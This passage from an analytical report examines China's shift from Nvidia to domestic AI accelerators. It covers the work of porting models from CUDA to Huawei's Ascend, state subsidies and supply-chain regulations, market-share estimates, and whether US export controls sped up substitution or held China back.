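CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, turns the operations in a model into instructions for Ascend chips. In August 2025, Huawei promised to release it as open source. Anyone who uses an Ascend chip needs CANN, but Huawei's development framework, MindSpore, is optional. Huawei maintains an adapter that lets PyTorch run on top of CANN, so a company can switch to Ascend chips without giving up PyTorch. Baidu's PaddlePaddle, open source since 2016, is another replacement for PyTorch and supports chips from several makers.

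No published rule obliges private developers to support Chinese chips, but officials have pressed them to do so. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the training runs kept failing. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and continued to work on Ascend for inference. A year later, the terms for buying Nvidia's H200s also assigned foreign chips to training and Chinese chips to inference.

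State media have since called for closer cooperation between chipmakers and AI model companies. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times article, reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to SenseTime's model SenseNova Loop-9B by the day of its release, 17 November 2026. This is an improvement, since chipmakers usually start this work after a model comes out. However, this model was fairly easy to support. If "9B" stands for nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the model takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a single accelerator.

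Training a large model on Chinese chips is harder, but state-owned China Telecom has done it by designing its 285-billion-parameter model, Xing 4.1 Preview, around the chip. According to the Korean news site iNews24, the company used 8,192 Ascend 910C chips and MindSpore for the whole process, and raised training throughput by 15 to 30 percent by fitting the model's structure to the hardware. But a model designed this way is tied to Huawei, much as older models are tied to Nvidia.

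The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is trying to avoid that with FlagOS, a software layer that lets developers write a model once and run it on different chips. It supports 35 chips from 21 manufacturers. Of the two approaches, FlagOS is much closer to the diversity of sources that TC260 recommended, although software written for many chips rarely achieves the full performance of any one of them.

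### Moving a model from CUDA to Ascend

Suppose the imaginary Hangzhou company with 2,000 imported accelerators decides to switch to Ascend, and its model is written in PyTorch. The first change is simple. Programmers install Huawei's adapter and change references to a CUDA device so that they refer to an Ascend one. PyTorch then sends each standard operation to CANN.

The difficulties begin with the model's basic operations, called operators. CANN has its own versions of the common ones, such as matrix multiplication. But the company's engineers have also written some directly in CUDA to make them faster, perhaps for attention, which a language model uses to weigh the earlier words in a text. CANN cannot run that code, so the engineers have to rewrite it for a chip with different memory and arithmetic units. An operator written without regard for these differences gives correct answers but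 runs slowly. Ascend's matrix unit, for example, multiplies 16-by-16 blocks of numbers. Because 1,000 is not a multiple of 16, the software pads a matrix with 1,000 rows to 1,008.

The next piece of software is the compiler, which turns the model's operations into instructions for the chip. A good compiler merges neighbouring operations. For example, if the model multiplies two matrices and then adds a third, the chip can do both in one step without sending the intermediate result to memory and back. Nvidia's compilers have had many more years of use, and a model that they handle well may run poorly on a new chip until engineers reorganise the model's code.

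The company must then check that the two versions of the model produce numbers that agree. Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In a common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart. A chip that works in this format throughout computes (2,048 + 1) + 1 as 2,048, because it rounds away each 1, but computes 2,048 + (1 + 1) as 2,050. Two chips that add in different orders can therefore give different results without either being faulty. Engineers feed the same input to both versions, compare the output layer by layer and look for differences too large for rounding to explain. For training, they also compare the two runs over thousands of steps, since small errors can build up until the model stops learning.

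Finally, the chips have to work together. In training, each chip processes part of the data and works out how the model's parameters should change, and then all the chips average their results. Nvidia's library for this is NCCL and Huawei's is HCCL. With a common method called ring all-reduce, each of N chips sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the results being averaged. If 2,000 chips each hold a full copy of a model with 10 billion parameters, and the results take two bytes per parameter, there are 20 gigabytes to average and each chip sends almost 40 gigabytes at every step. A slow connection anywhere delays all the chips, and a single chip failure can stop the training run.

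A company that only wants to run a finished model can skip the averaging and the long training comparisons. That makes it easier to start replacing Nvidia in inference than in training, so Beijing's request that companies use Chinese chips for inference is reasonable.

### Money and plans

State money supports both the makers and the buyers of Chinese chips. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) and invests by buying stakes in companies. A separate national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. The subsidy makes up for the extra power that Chinese chips need to do the same work.

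Two planning documents set the direction. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through the economy. It aims for more than 70 percent use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and it also promises support for AI chips and the software around them. The party Central Committee's October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in several core technologies, including integrated circuits and basic software. Both documents guide the officials who write budgets and local plans, but neither specifies which chips private companies must buy.

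The plans partly conflict. Wider use of AI requires more computing power, but the import controls limit one source of it before Chinese factories can make up the shortfall.

China also has to replace foreign inputs to its chips, because a Chinese accelerator may still depend on foreign memory, design software or machines. Press reports from December 2025 describe an unpublished rule that chipmakers adding capacity must buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. After the American rule of November 2026, Chinese AI chip companies turned to domestic suppliers and to developing key technologies themselves, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Industry insiders cited in the article expect the effect on supply to depend partly on whether domestic manufacturers have enough capacity.

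### The 2026 regulations and the Framework

In April 2026 the State Council published China's first comprehensive regulations on supply chain security. The 18 articles cover the whole economy and do not mention AI. The law firm Zhong Lun's commentary *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, which includes an English translation, describes the regulations as a basic rule from which ministries will develop more detailed ones.

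Articles 7 to 11 require ministries to draw up a list of critical sectors, monitor their sources of supply, build up reserves of goods and production capacity, and prepare emergency plans. TC260 left these practical measures out of the Framework. Whether they will help AI companies depends on whether the list includes accelerators, and its details are not yet clear. Article 12 directs companies and research institutes to ensure their core technologies are "safe and controllable", but it attaches no penalty and does not require Chinese products. Article 4 encourages companies to find "diversified supply channels".

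The regulations also allow retaliation. Under Article 14, the government may investigate and respond to discriminatory restrictions by foreign states. Under Article 15, the State Council can bar a foreign company from trading with or investing in China if the company interrupts normal transactions and causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply chains. Article 16 requires everyone in the country to comply. In June the Commerce Ministry added 22 articles on how investigations work, according to Xinhua's *China issues, implements rules for industrial, supply chain security investigations* (2026).

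Article 15 would be hard to use against Nvidia over its halt in November. Investigators would have to show that the halt did substantial harm, but the Chinese government had itself kept most of the chips in question out of the mainland. A ban on dealing with Nvidia would also cut off the millions of weaker cards that Chinese companies had ordered. The threat of retaliation is more useful against a supplier that China can do without. Analysts quoted in China Daily's *Industrial, supply chain rule enacted* (2026) say the regulations are a measured response to disruption by others and are not about decoupling.

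None of these measures rests on the Framework, a voluntary technical document that could hardly serve as the legal basis for a ban. Article 1 of the regulations names four laws as their basis, including the National Security Law and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The CAC cited China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws when it summoned Nvidia, and its Micron decision came 16 months before the Framework existed. The guidance on data centres and imports is unpublished, so nobody outside the government can say what officials cited for it. The measures share aims with the Framework and, in part, personnel, since the CAC, which oversees TC260, also handled the Micron review and questioned Nvidia about the H20.

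## Has replacing foreign technology made supply more secure?

Chinese AI companies are less exposed to a ban on foreign chips than they were in 2022, but mainly for running models. Several leading developers still appear to train models on Nvidia chips, including some that the United States does not allow into China. Chinese accelerators also depend on foreign memory, chipmaking machines and design software.

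### Who sells accelerators in China

Suppliers shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, when Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

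Other estimates differ considerably. The brokerage firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei had about equal market shares in China in 2025 and predicted that Nvidia's share would collapse in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that its share had already fallen from 95 percent to zero.

| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
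|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, shipments | 2025 | 2.2 million (55%) | 812,000 (20%) |
| IDC, shipments | First half of 2026 | 678,000 (34%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| Bernstein, market share | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% |
| Bernstein, forecast | 2026 | About 8% | About 50% |

Huang was probably talking about the advanced chips that Nvidia itself could sell to Chinese data centres. Similarly, Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no revenue from data centre computing in China for the quarter after October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But Nvidia's chips could still reach China without earning it revenue there, because a smuggler or reseller may buy them in another country.

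凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34 percent share, or whether they include the B200 and B300. Both are Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. Hardly any licensed H200s had reached China by mid-July, so the 678,000 were probably weaker chips, smuggled ones or a mixture.

Bernstein may measure the value of chips sold instead of the number, which would give expensive products more weight. Its 2026 figure is also a forecast, and Nvidia's share was far above 8 percent halfway through the year by IDC's count. IDC's numbers are the best guide to how many chips China gets, but they count a small inference card the same as a powerful training chip.

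### Running models and training them

Chinese chips have made the most progress in inference. In *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* ("Can large models run without Nvidia?"), an article on the business site Huxiu, 张贝贝 (2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu runs its models on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerators, which handles all of GLM-5.3-Flash's online traffic. A new export ban would not interrupt that service.

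Some developers have also trained large models entirely on Chinese chips. The biggest is LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan released in June 2026. Shen (2026) reports in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* that it has 1.6 trillion parameters, about as many as DeepSeek's flagship. It beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes an earlier family of models, the largest with over a trillion parameters, that China Telecom and Huawei trained entirely on Ascend chips.

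Chinese chips can train a very large model, but less efficiently than Nvidia's. Engineers measure this with model FLOPs utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that goes into the model's own calculations. 张贝贝 puts it at 30 to 35 percent for Huawei's Ascend 910C when it trains models with a trillion parameters, and 40 to 50 percent for Nvidia's H100. At the midpoints of these ranges, a company would need almost 40 percent more Ascend chips than H100s for the same job if both had the same top speed. The H100's top speed is higher, so the actual gap is larger.

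The best-documented case is in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. Its engineers post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, meaning they further trained the finished 1.6-trillion-parameter model. With the published settings, utilisation was only 11.67 percent. Communication between chips took up 52 percent of the running time. The model also uses sparse attention, which lets it look at only selected parts of a long text. The operators for this spent most of their running time moving data while the arithmetic units sat idle.

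The engineers divided the model differently among the chips, overlapped communication with calculation and rewrote the slowest operators, partly with an AI agent. These changes raised utilisation to 34.22 percent, nearly tripling the output of the same hardware, so some of the gap with Nvidia comes from software that Chinese engineers can improve without importing anything. But the group used only about 1,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, and post-training takes far less computing power than building such a model from scratch.

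### Traces of Nvidia in the newest models

DeepSeek has not disclosed all the chips it used to train V4. Huawei says DeepSeek used its chips for part of the training of the smaller version, V4-Flash, but DeepSeek did not specify whether it also used Nvidia's, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. In its paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company reports testing a method for overlapping communication and computation on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. The code it released for that method is written for Nvidia's CUDA platform.

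In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue used traces in finished models to identify the hardware behind them. Before training begins, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and the exact numbers depend partly on the hardware that generates them. Faint traces of these numbers survive training. DePue recovered them and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while older models from the same companies matched the previous generation of Nvidia chips.

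DePue confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3. This is strong evidence of which chips the developers used to create the models, but weaker evidence of which chips they used to train them. DeepSeek could have set up V4-Flash on Blackwell and then done part of the training on Ascend, in which case Huawei's statement would also be true.

A second source on Kimi K3, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026), reports that, according to the US government, Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds.

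| Model | Evidence on training chips | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | Chinese chips only | Developer |
| TeleChat3-MoE (China Telecom) | Ascend only | Developer and Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Ascend for part of training; traces of Blackwell | Huawei; outside analyst |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Blackwell, owned and rented | US government; outside analyst |

A developer that relies on smuggled chips has a less secure supply than one that buys chips under licence, because it can't count on the next delivery or on Nvidia's help with repairs. The American rule of November 2026 also restricts the alternative of renting chips abroad.

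### What Chinese accelerators still need from abroad

In 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C and found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had probably stockpiled these parts before the rules tightened. A stockpile like this protects against a cut-off only until it runs out.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made nearly all of it in 2025. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its next accelerators would use HBM of its own design. Memory limits what engineers can do with the chips they have. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a report on an image and language model trained and run entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, calls memory per chip the "binding constraint" on training.

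Advanced manufacturing is another bottleneck. SMIC, the Chinese company that now makes most of Huawei's chips, cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. It uses older machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and produces more defective chips. The older machines are also mostly foreign, and they need parts and maintenance.

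Chip designers also depend on software from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from the American arm of Siemens. In May 2025 the US government restricted sales of this software to China, and lifted the restriction about six weeks later as part of a trade deal. This closely matches what TC260 had warned of the year before.

### How many chips China can make

Estimates of Chinese output vary widely. Kessler, the US export control official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei cards shipped. Kessler may have been wrong, but he was estimating production, while IDC counted shipments, which could include cards with stockpiled TSMC processors.

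DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research and news company, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end data-centre accelerators in 2026, 136 percent more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, whereas IDC counted 1.65 million cards from Chinese suppliers that year. DIGITIMES must therefore leave out many weaker cards that IDC includes, so comparing its 2026 forecast with IDC's 2025 total would badly underestimate the growth.

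Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies (single pieces of silicon) for all its Ascend products. Each 910C contains two dies, so the same output can look twice as large when counted in dies instead of chips. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than half of the domestic market, which would be over a million high-end accelerators if that share applies to its forecast. Huawei's 572,000 in the first half of the year is roughly on pace for that. DIGITIMES puts the Chinese companies' share of the world market at only about 13 percent.

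### The costs of switching

The main short-term drawback is less computing power. An analyst told ABC News in June that demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply. Moonshot had to stop accepting new users after it released Kimi K3 because it lacked computing power. 张贝贝 sees a price rise for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a sign of the same shortage.

Leaving CUDA also takes work, and the amount depends on the model. *Intern Lumina U2* redirected all its CUDA calls to Ascend by importing one extra piece of software, but had to rebuild a fast operator that had no Ascend version. Ascend was easier in one respect because it could load part of the trained model directly, while the Nvidia version had to convert that part and store a second copy.

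Yu (2026), a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, had more trouble setting up two demanding services based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend chips, as described in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*. Getting the services to work took twelve changes to the inference software's source code. Yu also had to switch off several features that would have made the services faster, because those features caused wrong results or crashes. The chips still failed occasionally under heavy load.

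One of the faults produced no error message. When Yu split the model between two groups of chips, the software merged data that should have stayed separate, and the model's answers got worse. After the repairs, the image model scored as well as the reference version or better. The study covers one machine and one generation of software, and it has no matching test on Nvidia chips. Newer versions of the software may have fixed many of the faults.

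These were ordinary bugs, not backdoors. They still matter for component compromise, because software with fewer users has had fewer people looking for its mistakes. Nvidia's software has security flaws as well, and no good count shows which has more. A Chinese company that moves to CANN gets code that a foreign government is less likely to control, but that its own engineers understand less well than the code it replaced.

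### Fewer foreign suppliers, fewer suppliers

TC260 recommended diverse sources, and the national market has so far become more diverse. Based on IDC's figures, two accelerators picked at random from those shipped in 2025 had about a 35 percent chance of coming from the same company. For the first half of 2026, the chance was between 20 and 24 percent. Nvidia had lost its majority, and Huawei and several smaller companies had split the share it lost.

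This may not last. If Bernstein's forecast of 50 percent for Huawei comes true, the chance will be at least 25 percent, and it will keep rising if Huawei keeps growing. The smaller Chinese companies are also less independent of each other than they look, since they compete for the same limited manufacturing capacity.

The trade-off is clearer for a single buyer. Suppose the imaginary company in Hangzhou needs 1,000 accelerators a year. It thinks that in any given year there is a 20 percent chance that Washington will stop Nvidia's deliveries and a 15 percent chance that Huawei will fail to deliver, perhaps because a factory has problems or the state's own projects come first. Assume for now that the two events are unrelated.

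If the buyer orders only from Nvidia, it has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing. If it splits the order equally, it gets nothing only when both suppliers fail, which has a 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percent, chance of happening. If it orders only from Huawei, an American ban no longer affects it, but its chance of getting nothing is 15 percent, five times as high as with the split order.

Now suppose Huawei still needs foreign memory or machine parts, and an American ban would also stop its deliveries half the time. Huawei's chance of delivering is then 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5 percent.

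| Order | No chips, if risks are unrelated | No chips, if a ban can also stop Huawei | Average shortfall in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia | 20% | 20% | 200 and 200 chips |
| Half each | 3% | 11.5% | 175 and 218 chips |
| All Huawei | 15% | 23.5% | 150 and 235 chips |

In the second case, buying only Chinese chips is the worst plan by either measure. The probabilities are invented, and a company that was nearly certain of a ban would be right to choose Huawei. But the example shows why a rise in Huawei's market share is little evidence of security unless Huawei's suppliers are secure too.

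### Did export controls speed up substitution or hold China back?

American controls may have created the Chinese competitors they were meant to prevent. Huang says that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the market before the controls, and it now has about a third. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes an industry under pressure to build a range of chips for China's leading models rather than a single copy of Nvidia's.

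The timing is consistent with the controls having driven substitution, but it does not show how much of it they caused. Xi was calling for Chinese core technology in 2016, long before the chip controls, and in 2026 Beijing kept out H200s that Washington had licensed. The controls probably made substitution much faster, because they gave Chinese companies that would rather have bought Nvidia's chips a reason to help Huawei fix its own. Huang also has a commercial interest in arguing that the controls failed.

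The other reading is that the controls still limit what China can train. IDC's market-share figures imply that all suppliers together shipped about 2 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, the same pace as in 2025. Chinese companies filled the gap Nvidia left but added little to the total. Meanwhile, Nvidia's worldwide data centre revenue more than doubled in a year. Even 经济日报, in an article celebrating Huawei's growth, says China needs to replace foreign high-end training chips faster.

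Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that tighter controls on chips, equipment and remote access could widen the American lead considerably over the next three to five years. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest in such controls. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports also cause some of the shortage.

The two readings are compatible because one is about the Chinese share of the market and the other is about total computing power. MiniMax provides evidence for both. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that the company's founder, Yan Junjie, rated its new model, M4, at only 50 out of 100 in December 2026 and blamed limited computing power. He also said that the shortage had led his team to redesign the whole system, and that M4 had become 55 times as efficient in two months.
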